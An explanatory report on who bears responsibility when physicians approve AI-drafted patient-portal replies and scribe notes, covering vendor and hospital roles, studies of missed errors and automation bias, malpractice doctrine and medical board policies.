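# Who is responsible when a professional approves a draft written by a vendor's AI

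## How an AI draft reaches the person who approves it

An AI draft is text that an AI system writes for a person to review, edit and approve before it takes effect. In medicine, such drafts include replies to patients' messages and notes of consultations. Lawyers sign briefs drafted by AI, and police officers file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. The approver, meaning the professional who signs, sends or files the text, usually had no part in choosing the AI model. If an error in an approved draft harms someone, a court may have to decide how to divide the loss between the approver and the companies and institutions that provided the AI system.

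Four parties produce a typical draft. The model developer, such as OpenAI, trains the underlying AI model. The integrator, such as Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, builds that model into a product. The institution is the hospital, firm or agency that buys the product, configures it and provides it to staff. The approver generally works for the institution. The vendor is whichever company sells the finished product, usually the integrator.

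### How common AI drafts are

AI-drafted replies are a response to a sharp rise in patient messages. A study of about 8 billion encounters found that American patients' online portal messages rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year between 2020 and 2025, while office visits rose by only 17% (AJMC, 2026).

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 81% of physicians reported some awareness or use of AI in their practice. That figure combines the 72% who used at least one tool and the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Fewer used AI for drafting. Nineteen percent had it draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

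Professionals with access to a drafting tool do not always rely on it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers live pilots in which clinicians used between about 12% and 36% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in such pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it. These were mostly early trials with older models. Epic has since spread its AI widely. The company said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers use it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The same article puts Epic's share of the American market for acute-care hospital records at 43.7%.

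AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have spread faster. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, found that in June 2025, 62.6% of 2,784 American hospitals on Epic's system belonged to health systems that had adopted a scribe or were installing one. In Britain, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners reported using a scribe in August 2025, while *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 did. Nearly three quarters of the doctors in the second survey were under 45, and neither survey establishes the national rate.

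### The warfarin case

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and writes to her physician through the portal to ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Ibuprofen is risky for her. It irritates the stomach lining and hampers platelets, the blood cells that plug small wounds, so taking it with warfarin raises the chance of a serious bleed. The integrator's software files her message as a general question. It sends the model her words, her age and her allergies, but leaves out her medication list. The model drafts a friendly reply that says yes, at the usual dose and with food. Her physician, with dozens of messages still to clear, sees nothing odd and sends it after a few seconds. A week later she is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

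The case is invented, but a real drafting tool also worked without the medication list for some messages. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of Epic's drafting tool at Ohio State University in 2023 and 2024. Epic's filter sorted messages into two groups. "Clerical" messages, which included requests about medications and test results, went to the model with the patient's outpatient medication list. "General" messages, which covered everything else, went with the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but no medications. A question about a sore knee could easily have been sorted into the general group.

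### What each party controls and can see

The model developer finished most of its work long before the patient wrote. Its staff chose the training data, shaped how the model answers questions, tested it and decided what to tell customers about its weaknesses. They do not see the patient's message. Epic's tool can reach OpenAI's models through the cloud service of a fifth company, Microsoft, which states that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts and outputs. Microsoft employees may read samples that its monitoring has flagged as possible abuse, but the monitoring is unlikely to flag a polite wrong answer about a painkiller. The developer would therefore learn of the error only if somebody told it.

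The developer may be at fault for how the model behaves when information is missing. A pharmacist who got the same question from a stranger would first ask what else that person takes. If the developer knew that its model tended to skip that step, and neither corrected the tendency nor warned integrators about it, the patient has a complaint against the developer. The developer would naturally reply that it supplied a general-purpose model and that others wrote the instructions for this use.

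The integrator sets those instructions, at least at first. Its software puts each patient's message into a prompt that tells the model how to answer and supplies selected facts from the record. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) examined drafts generated with Epic's standard prompts at NYU in 2023. The facts supplied depended on the type of message, so the prompt for a refill request included the active medication list, and the prompt for a message about laboratory results included recent results. The integrator therefore decides, or at least proposes, which facts to leave out. In the warfarin case, its possible failing is that it left out the one fact that mattered and put nothing on the screen to alert the physician to the omission.

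The software could apparently have included the patient's medication list in the prompt. UW Health in Wisconsin ran the same Epic tool with prompts that included medications and the most recent clinical note, according to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding to patient inquiries*. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital-built system that puts active medications and allergies into every prompt. Emory Healthcare's version of the Epic tool has sorted messages into 16 categories since May 2025. A message can belong to several categories, so a question about both medicines and test results brings in the data for both. A better model would also help, since its drafts might include a question about other medicines, but it could not use a medication list that the software hadn't sent.

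The institution can change much of this. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) explains how Emory's staff did so, from the categories just described to the wording of the prompts. A team of physicians, nurses and informatics specialists rewrote Epic's original instructions. They added an instruction not to discuss medications or allergies that the patient had not mentioned, unless clinical needs required it. This is a sensible way to reduce clutter, but it could suppress a warning that a patient on warfarin needs. When an upgrade to the GPT-5.1 model in April 2026 produced drafts full of advice about worsening symptoms, Emory added another instruction to omit precautionary emergency advice unless the model was told to include it.

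Lee and colleagues attribute the limits on patient data at Ohio State to the institution's privacy concerns, the price of sending more text to the model and limits on processing time, so there too the limits were not simply Epic's doing. The same omission may therefore be the integrator's fault at one hospital and the hospital's own fault at another, and a court would need the configuration records to tell which.

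The institution also decides who may use the tool and under what conditions. Emory requires users to watch a training video, take a quiz and sign a statement that they understand the AI's limitations. Its policy is to telephone patients whose messages mention symptoms that need investigation. An institution can also see more of the messages, drafts and replies than anyone else in the chain. At the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, used the hospital's audit logs to time each reply and compared every draft with the message the clinician finally sent. A hospital with such logs can find out whether its physicians are approving drug advice in five seconds. In the warfarin case, the hospital may have failed by never testing the tool on patients taking high-risk drugs, or by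 giving physicians more messages than they could properly read and not looking at the results.

Sometimes an institution is barely involved. In a survey by Derksen and colleagues, 63% of current scribe users had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% said their practice had commissioned it. A doctor who picks the product alone takes on much of the institution's role without its informatics staff.

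The approver decides the final text but knows the least about how it was produced. In Groningen, the clinician saw the patient's message beside the draft and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send a draft without opening it for review. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth of its wording. Clinicians who kept that much took a median of 53 seconds to read and begin, then 74 seconds to write. The physician in the warfarin case is much faster, but a median doesn't show how quickly clinicians work at the end of a long day.

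The Groningen clinicians had no access to the prompts, and an agreement with Epic barred the researchers from publishing them. A physician in that position cannot tell from a fluent draft whether the model had the medication list, but can open the chart. The physician may be at fault for sending advice about a drug without checking which drugs the patient already takes, when both the question and the record were available.

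The patient may be misled about that check. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study from the University of California San Diego, includes a sample draft that ends with a notice that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. The notice was part of the draft, so it was there before anyone had reviewed it.

### Legal liability and other kinds of responsibility

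When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% putting them first. Four bodies of law bear on who is liable, and they work differently.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The patient must show that a party owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury. Malpractice is negligence by a professional and is the obvious claim against her physician, but she could in principle allege negligence against any of the four parties. Under product liability, a maker or seller can owe damages for supplying a defective product, in some cases even if it took every reasonable precaution. Whether a drafting tool counts as a product is a separate question.

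Contract law enforces promises between those who made them. The hospital's contract with Epic may let the hospital recover some of what it pays the patient, or may rule that out. The patient did not sign the contract and normally cannot sue under it. Public regulators set rules for products and professions. They can act before anyone is hurt, and they can impose fines or withdraw a product, but the patient does not receive the fines. Proof that a company broke a rule may still help her negligence claim.

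Legal liability can differ from moral responsibility. An employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong, and an engineer who noticed the missing medication list and kept quiet may deserve blame without ever being held liable in court. Professional responsibility differs from both because it comes with the licence. A medical board could discipline the physician for careless messaging even if the patient had thrown the ibuprofen away and had no injury to sue over.

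In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use them, that users know their own uses but not the failure modes, and that nobody sees the whole chain. They say that placing every regulatory obligation on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are writing mainly about AI that acts without anyone's approval. Where a person makes the final decision, they think the existing allocation of responsibility is unchanged, and they expect the regulated organisation to prevent rubber-stamping through training and procedures.

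The warfarin case fits that division poorly. The physician made the final decision but could not tell from the screen what the model had lacked. NHS England has taken a simpler position on AI scribes. According to Derksen and colleagues, it wrote to general practitioners in June 2025 that the individual user or the practice is liable. This is the health service's own position, and it would not stop an injured patient from suing the scribe's maker as well.

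## How often approvers catch the errors

If the individual user or the practice is responsible for an AI scribe's mistakes, as NHS England says, the patient depends on the user to find them. According to *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training junior doctors to use scribes, this assumes that the user is competent at reviewing drafts and actually reviews them. The paper says published studies of scribes establish neither, because they have mostly measured time saved and clinicians' workload. A few experiments address the question more directly, and their results are not encouraging.

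### A test with planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the closest thing to a direct test, a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

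PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, only five noticed the problem with the child, and only one corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

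Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, depending on the draft, sent the faulty reply unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the facts. This is a problem for hospitals because their logs record edits but not checks.

The experiment had only 20 physicians, so its 65% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%. All of them worked in the Baltimore-Washington area. They may have been less careful than usual because the patients were fictitious, or more careful because researchers were watching. No comparison group wrote replies without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same mistakes physicians would have made alone. Without a draft, a physician would probably not have misspelt the drug name the same way, but might still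 have missed the ketoacidosis.

Biro and colleagues suspected that approvers missed errors partly because most of the drafts were good. Fourteen of the 18 contained no planted error, and people watch a machine less closely when it is usually right. If so, a more accurate model would produce fewer errors, but its users would catch a smaller share of them.

### Errors in AI scribes' notes

Biro and colleagues chose how many errors to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted the errors that three commercial scribes made on their own. The researchers did the work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers to evaluate. They used none of the company's products in the study, and they released their prompts and findings.

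The researchers ran 142 consultations through the scribes and obtained 565 notes. No real patients took part. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. AI models searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. The remaining 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

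The scribes had no patient records to draw on. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would normally have the patient's name, sex and visit date. Without the findings about invented identities and dates, the rate drops to 24.8%.

The strictness of the checking matters far more. The original instruction told the models to reject a possible error if they could find any defensible reason to. For a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues gave one of these models the same evidence but told it to keep any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. Neither figure is the true rate, because the two instructions set different standards for what counts as an error.

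A hospital choosing between two scribes can therefore learn little from the error rates that vendors advertise. A vendor that reports 10% may have a better product than one that reports 30%, or it may just have used a more lenient test. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that advertised a 90.2% capture rate but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it sets no standard for calculating that rate. A careful buyer would ask for the instructions the vendor used to count errors, or run the same consultations through both products and apply one test to all the notes. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model fees for their 565 notes. A much smaller trial would be less conclusive, because their sample of 115 notes gave a confidence interval of 20.5%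 to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

Fox and colleagues did not test whether a clinician would have caught these errors before signing, but they cite a study of another scribe in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The scribe's vendor ran that study, and some of the reviewer's extra findings may be false alarms. In related work, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether flagged errors were genuine, which makes it hard to score approvers on the errors they miss.

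### Invented facts and missing facts

An AI draft can include something false or leave out something important, and Fox and colleagues found both kinds of error. Two of the AI scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another note recorded a prescription but left out the patient's answer to a question about allergies.

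A physician who remembers the consultation may find the nifedipine odd when it appears on the screen, but a missing allergy gives the physician nothing to react to. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, makes the point that noticing an absence is harder than correcting a visible mistake. Fluent writing adds to the difficulty because it leaves no obvious gap. To find what is missing, the approver has to list the important facts from memory or from the chart and compare them with the draft, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save. Jurors will first learn of the omission after somebody has named the missing fact, when its absence looks glaring.

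The error in the warfarin case is of both kinds. The advice is false, but only because of a drug the draft does not mention. A physician who has forgotten about that drug would see a sensible answer to an ordinary question.

The measured share of errors that are omissions depends on the counting method. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' study. Fox and colleagues' checkers dismissed a reported omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, and they upheld reported omissions only a quarter as often as reported inventions. The share of notes with an omission differs much less between studies. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot with real patients in which 31 physicians used a scribe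 and rated 356 of the resulting notes. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. These physicians knew that they were looking for errors, and they could report only the omissions they noticed.

### What professionals do with real drafts

Hospital logs show how often professionals use AI drafts, but not whether they are right to use them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved. Drafts shortened the time to reply by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The software produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so it also gave staff a lot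 of unnecessary reading.

Professionals who leave most drafts unused are not approving everything they see, but the logs do not show whether they rejected the dangerous drafts and kept the safe ones. Physicians favoured shorter drafts, for example, so some rejected drafts may have been accurate but long. The danger to patients comes from the drafts that professionals use, and a low rate of use does not measure how carefully they read those.

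In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a Stanford study by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, a physician examined 100 AI-drafted replies to real messages and found errors in 57. Nearly all of the errors involved clinical reasoning. Half of the sample came from drafts that an automated checker had already flagged, so the error rate among ordinary drafts is probably lower.

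*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger project at Dartmouth, which collected 146,000 exchanges in which a clinician had answered a patient's message. The researchers used most of the exchanges to train models, then had models draft replies to several hundred test messages and estimated how much editing would turn each draft into the reply a clinician had written. No clinician edited an AI draft in live use. The best models would have cut the editing by about a quarter. A reply by a different clinician would have cut it by 24%. Clinicians differ in what they would write, so a heavily edited draft is not necessarily a bad one.

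A more systematic difference from clinicians' replies was that the drafts rarely asked questions. Clinicians asked about medication in 30% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 5%. For questions about symptoms, the figures were 36% and 2%. The models instead offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

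These percentages come from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and stronger models may ask more questions. Training on examples built around clinicians' priorities raised the share of drafts with a medication question to 20%. Still, the warfarin draft also fails to ask a question, and this is easy to miss because the answer looks finished.

### Automation bias and time pressure

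Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias in medicine from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

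The radiologists saw a category rather than written text. The same review considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes people even more trusting, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did test written advice. In this randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group's average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73.3%, against 84.9% in the first group, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. Since half of the second group's cases contained no planted error,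 the average probably understates how much the errors lowered scores in the other half.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them. It was also far longer than the video and quiz that Emory requires of its staff.

Checking also takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. The physician in the warfarin case would have to leave the message, open the medication list and come back, and repeat this for dozens of other patients. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's note. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that comes to an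 hour and a half of editing, even though the institution bought the scribe to save time.

Physicians do not defer to AI in every setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the researchers could not distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not. They took this as strong evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. But these physicians still had to conduct the consultation themselves, whereas an approver starts with the finished text and may not speak to the patient.

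### Tests of better review

On-screen warnings can help approvers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them with 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three of the cases the advice contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, that group saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgement of three different AI models. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians received both kinds of warning together, so it is unclear from this trial which one worked. The traffic light can also mislead, because the approver sees green beside any error the checking models miss.

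Highlighting individual sentences gives the reviewer something more specific to check. *CARE* (2026) describes software that flags statements in a medical summary the source does not support, as well as source sentences the summary may have wrongly left out. Clinicians who saw the flags removed or rewrote 56% of the invented sentences and left the rest unchanged. Only three clinicians took part, all co-authors of the paper, and they worked on benchmark tasks.

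Other designs link each statement to its source. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* evaluates an interface in which clicking a sentence opens the original clinical note at the matching passage. The evaluation covered usability, not how many errors the interface helped people catch. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot with linked summaries for heart failure patients, in which physicians often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. Links can also mislead. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that readers tend to treat a citation as proof whether or not they open it, and favours short exact quotations, which take less effort to check. Neither links nor quotations would have helped much in the warfarin case, because the model never had the medication list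 to cite.

A second AI model could check the draft before the approver sees it. Chen and colleagues built such a checker at Stanford and gave it up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians had sent. Its list of errors matched the physician's on 50 of 100 drafts with these examples and 33 without them. Even with the examples, an approver could not safely rely on it.

Automated checkers, like people, also struggle to spot omissions. Fox and colleagues summarise a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested AI models on notes with known errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at spotting added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at spotting missing content. They did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9%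 of the notes with an omission and 58.9% of the omissions that mattered most clinically, while wrongly flagging 6.2% of clean notes.

An institution could also require approvers to change something in a draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this to help much, since many physicians in their experiment edited a faulty draft and sent it with the error still in it. A hospital would probably learn more by repeating the experiment with its own staff and fictitious patients.

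### How professionals do without AI

Approvers do catch many errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Biro's physicians did far worse, and the kind of error may explain some of the difference. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, and AI scribes occasionally do too. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. Another draft advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy. The cardiologists caught both errors. Fox and colleagues found a note that gave half the paracetamol dose the clinician had prescribed. The sentence read normally, so a tired reader would have much less reason to question it.

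Professionals also make errors when they write without AI. *Reverse Probing* (2026) uses a set of hospital discharge summaries in which experts marked every statement that the patient's hospital record did not support. The 100 summaries written by doctors averaged 2.86 unsupported passages, compared with 1.14 for the 100 written by AI. Some unsupported passages may be true, since a doctor may have added a detail from memory or from another part of the chart. Even so, the comparison weakens the assumption that drafts written by people are safer.

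AI does less well in comparisons of consultation notes. Fox and colleagues report that one scribe vendor found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They also cite an independent comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. The results were closer in emergency departments. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of 710 visits in which AI notes matched human scribes' notes for adults but were worse for children. Small and colleagues found that AI-drafted replies to patient messages from 2023 matched professionals' replies in information quality.

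Most of these comparisons are between unreviewed AI drafts and human writing, but patients receive drafts that someone has approved. To judge whether approval makes the arrangement safe, a hospital would need the error rates of approved drafts and of text the same professionals wrote alone, measured by the same standard. Fox and colleagues propose a study that would provide part of this data. Clinicians would review the faulty notes at a realistic speed, and the researchers would count the errors they caught.

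## What the approving professional and the institution answer for

Physicians miss many of the errors in AI drafts, but a patient injured by one would probably still sue her physician first. Like any American negligence claim, her malpractice claim would require her to show that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not.

### The warfarin case as a malpractice claim

Duty is easy to establish. A physician owes a patient reasonable care in treating her, and answering her question about a drug is part of that treatment, no matter who or what wrote the answer.

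Breach means falling below the standard of care, which in malpractice cases is roughly what a competent physician in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. Expert witnesses, usually other physicians, tell the jury what that is. In the warfarin case, they would testify that a competent physician who gets a question about ibuprofen finds out what else the patient takes, as was true long before AI drafts existed. The patient's lawyer wouldn't need another argument, but might also argue that approving any draft after a few seconds is careless in itself. That is harder to win because nobody has settled how long a physician should spend on a draft.

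Causation has two parts. The patient must have taken the ibuprofen because of the reply, and her asking first suggests that she would not have taken it if told not to. The ibuprofen must also have caused the bleed, which is less certain, since patients on warfarin sometimes bleed without taking ibuprofen. If adding ibuprofen triples the risk, two out of three bleeds among patients taking both drugs would not have happened without it, which meets the "more likely than not" standard. If it raises the risk by only half, the figure is one in three, and she would need further evidence, such as an ulcer of the kind that ibuprofen typically causes. Damage is again simple to show, because she has hospital bills, lost wages and pain.

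Errors in notes are usually harder to connect to an injury. WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a post on a Washington law journal's blog, lists four conditions that must be met: the scribe makes a clinically significant error, the physician fails to correct it, the resulting note falls below the standard of care, and the error harms the patient. A note that omits a drug allergy may hurt nobody until another clinician relies on it to prescribe, and that clinician may have been careless too.

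### What a signature adds

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry about it in a hospital's medical records. Medicare has a similar rule for scribes. According to Noridian's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, guidance from a company that handles Medicare claims, the scribe need not sign a note because the treating clinician's signature affirms that it adequately documents the care. This arrangement extends easily to AI scribes. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Documentation* (2018), a policy amended in January 2026, makes licensees responsible for the accuracy of their notes whether they use dictation software or AI. Judges similarly hold lawyers responsible and have sanctioned some for signing briefs with invented citations.

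The physician's duty comes from treating the patient, not from signing the reply, so an unsigned reply with the same advice would be just as negligent. The signature mainly makes it difficult for the physician to argue later that the words were someone else's.

Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports that a physician's electronic signature attests that the physician has reviewed the note and vouches for its contents, but that a one-click "note reviewed" is increasingly seen as weak evidence of a real review. A physician who clicks without reading therefore takes on responsibility for the note but gets little protection.

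Shryock also reports that legal commentators apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine to AI notes. The doctrine fits awkwardly because courts developed it to hold surgeons liable for other people's mistakes in the operating room, and many courts have since narrowed or abandoned it. A patient suing over an AI draft does not need the doctrine, because the physician's own failure to check the draft is enough to support the claim.

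### When colleagues use the same tool

If the standard of care depends on what competent colleagues do, it could change as they adopt drafting tools. The physician's expert might testify, for example, that everyone in the practice approves routine drafts after a glance. In most negligence cases, an industry's habits are only one piece of evidence about what is reasonable. Courts give custom more weight in medicine, so a bad habit might become a defence if enough physicians shared it.

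The defence has limits. The defendant is compared with competent physicians, so the patient's expert can say that competent physicians open the medication list, even if the defendant's colleagues do not. Courts have occasionally found a whole specialty's custom inadequate. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and opening a medication list likewise takes little effort and does no harm. But most courts have not followed *Helling*, so the patient would be unwise to depend on it.

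The physician's lawyer might also cite the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which most physicians missed planted errors, to argue that missing one isn't negligent. That may be true of a physician who checked the draft properly. But a jury judges how the physician behaved, and the physician in the warfarin case never opened the medication list. The experiment would also weaken the hospital's position, because it gave hospitals reason to doubt that a quick read catches dangerous errors.

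Physicians who write every reply themselves are safe for now from liability for not using AI drafts. Courts generally protect a practice that even a respectable minority of the profession follows, and the American Medical Association's survey suggests that these physicians are still in the majority.

### Following a wrong draft and ignoring a right one

A physician who gives standard care is usually protected from liability, even if the AI suggested something else that would have worked better. The physician who sent the warfarin draft departed from standard care and injured the patient, which usually exposes a physician to liability even if the AI recommended the departure.

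Suppose the software had included the medication list, and the draft correctly told the patient to avoid ibuprofen. The physician, tired of drafts padded with warnings, deletes this warning and tells the patient she can take it. The breach is the same as before, but the evidence is much worse, because the hospital's log would contain both the correct warning and the edit that removed it.

A physician who ignores AI advice that is better than current practice is generally not negligent today. If competent colleagues come to rely on such advice, ignoring it could become a breach of duty, probably sooner for some tasks than for others.

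Jurors may be more forgiving than legal doctrine suggests. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 people short accounts of physicians who received AI advice and then injured a patient. Most did not think that a physician who followed the AI's advice to give nonstandard treatment should be liable. They were more divided about a physician who rejected such advice. Real jurors, however, also hear from experts and take instructions from a judge. The accounts also involved a choice between treatments, and jurors might be less sympathetic to a physician who skipped an ordinary check.

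The Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of the boards that license physicians, states in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why. Following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". The Federation also says that a physician who departs from a recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it.

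This advice is reasonable for a proposed diagnosis, but it would be unworkable for every drafted message. Taken literally, it would require the professionals at the New York health system, who left most of their drafts unused, to justify in writing every draft they discarded, which could easily take longer than answering the patient. A physician should probably record the reason for overriding a specific drug warning, but does not need to explain deleting a long-winded paragraph.

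### What medical boards expect

Medical boards can discipline the physicians they license, but they do not regulate the tools. The Federation of State Medical Boards therefore focuses on the physician, whom it considers "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. Read literally, this is stricter than malpractice law, under which a physician who took reasonable care is not liable even if the patient was hurt. But the Federation also says that accountability should increase with the risk to patients and with how closely the tool's function resembles the practice of medicine. It expects physicians to review AI-generated records for accuracy. Poor record-keeping was already the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

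The Federation also recommends that hospitals that choose AI tools to support clinical decisions educate physicians about them, give physicians access to performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work. Physicians can be penalized for failing in their duties, but a medical board has no power to discipline a hospital that ignores these recommendations. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reads the Federation's statement as leaving the onus on doctors even if the hospital supplies the AI.

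Several states have taken a similar position. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) set out what the board expected of licensees "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". The current version, *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025), holds licensees legally and professionally responsible for any care decision that AI influenced. Penalties range from a letter of concern to loss of the licence.

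In 2025 the Texas Legislature allowed practitioners to use AI to make recommendations on diagnosis or treatment if they review all the records it creates to standards set by the state's medical board. According to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, violations can lead to financial penalties, and repeat offenders can lose their licences.

Physicians have objected to some of these demands. The Washington State Medical Association's AI committee raised concerns about a policy proposed by the state's medical commission because it made physicians responsible for understanding algorithms whose details may be proprietary (WSMA, 2024). The Federation's statement has the same weakness. It expects physicians to know about a tool's design and training data, but the clinicians in Groningen couldn't even see the prompts.

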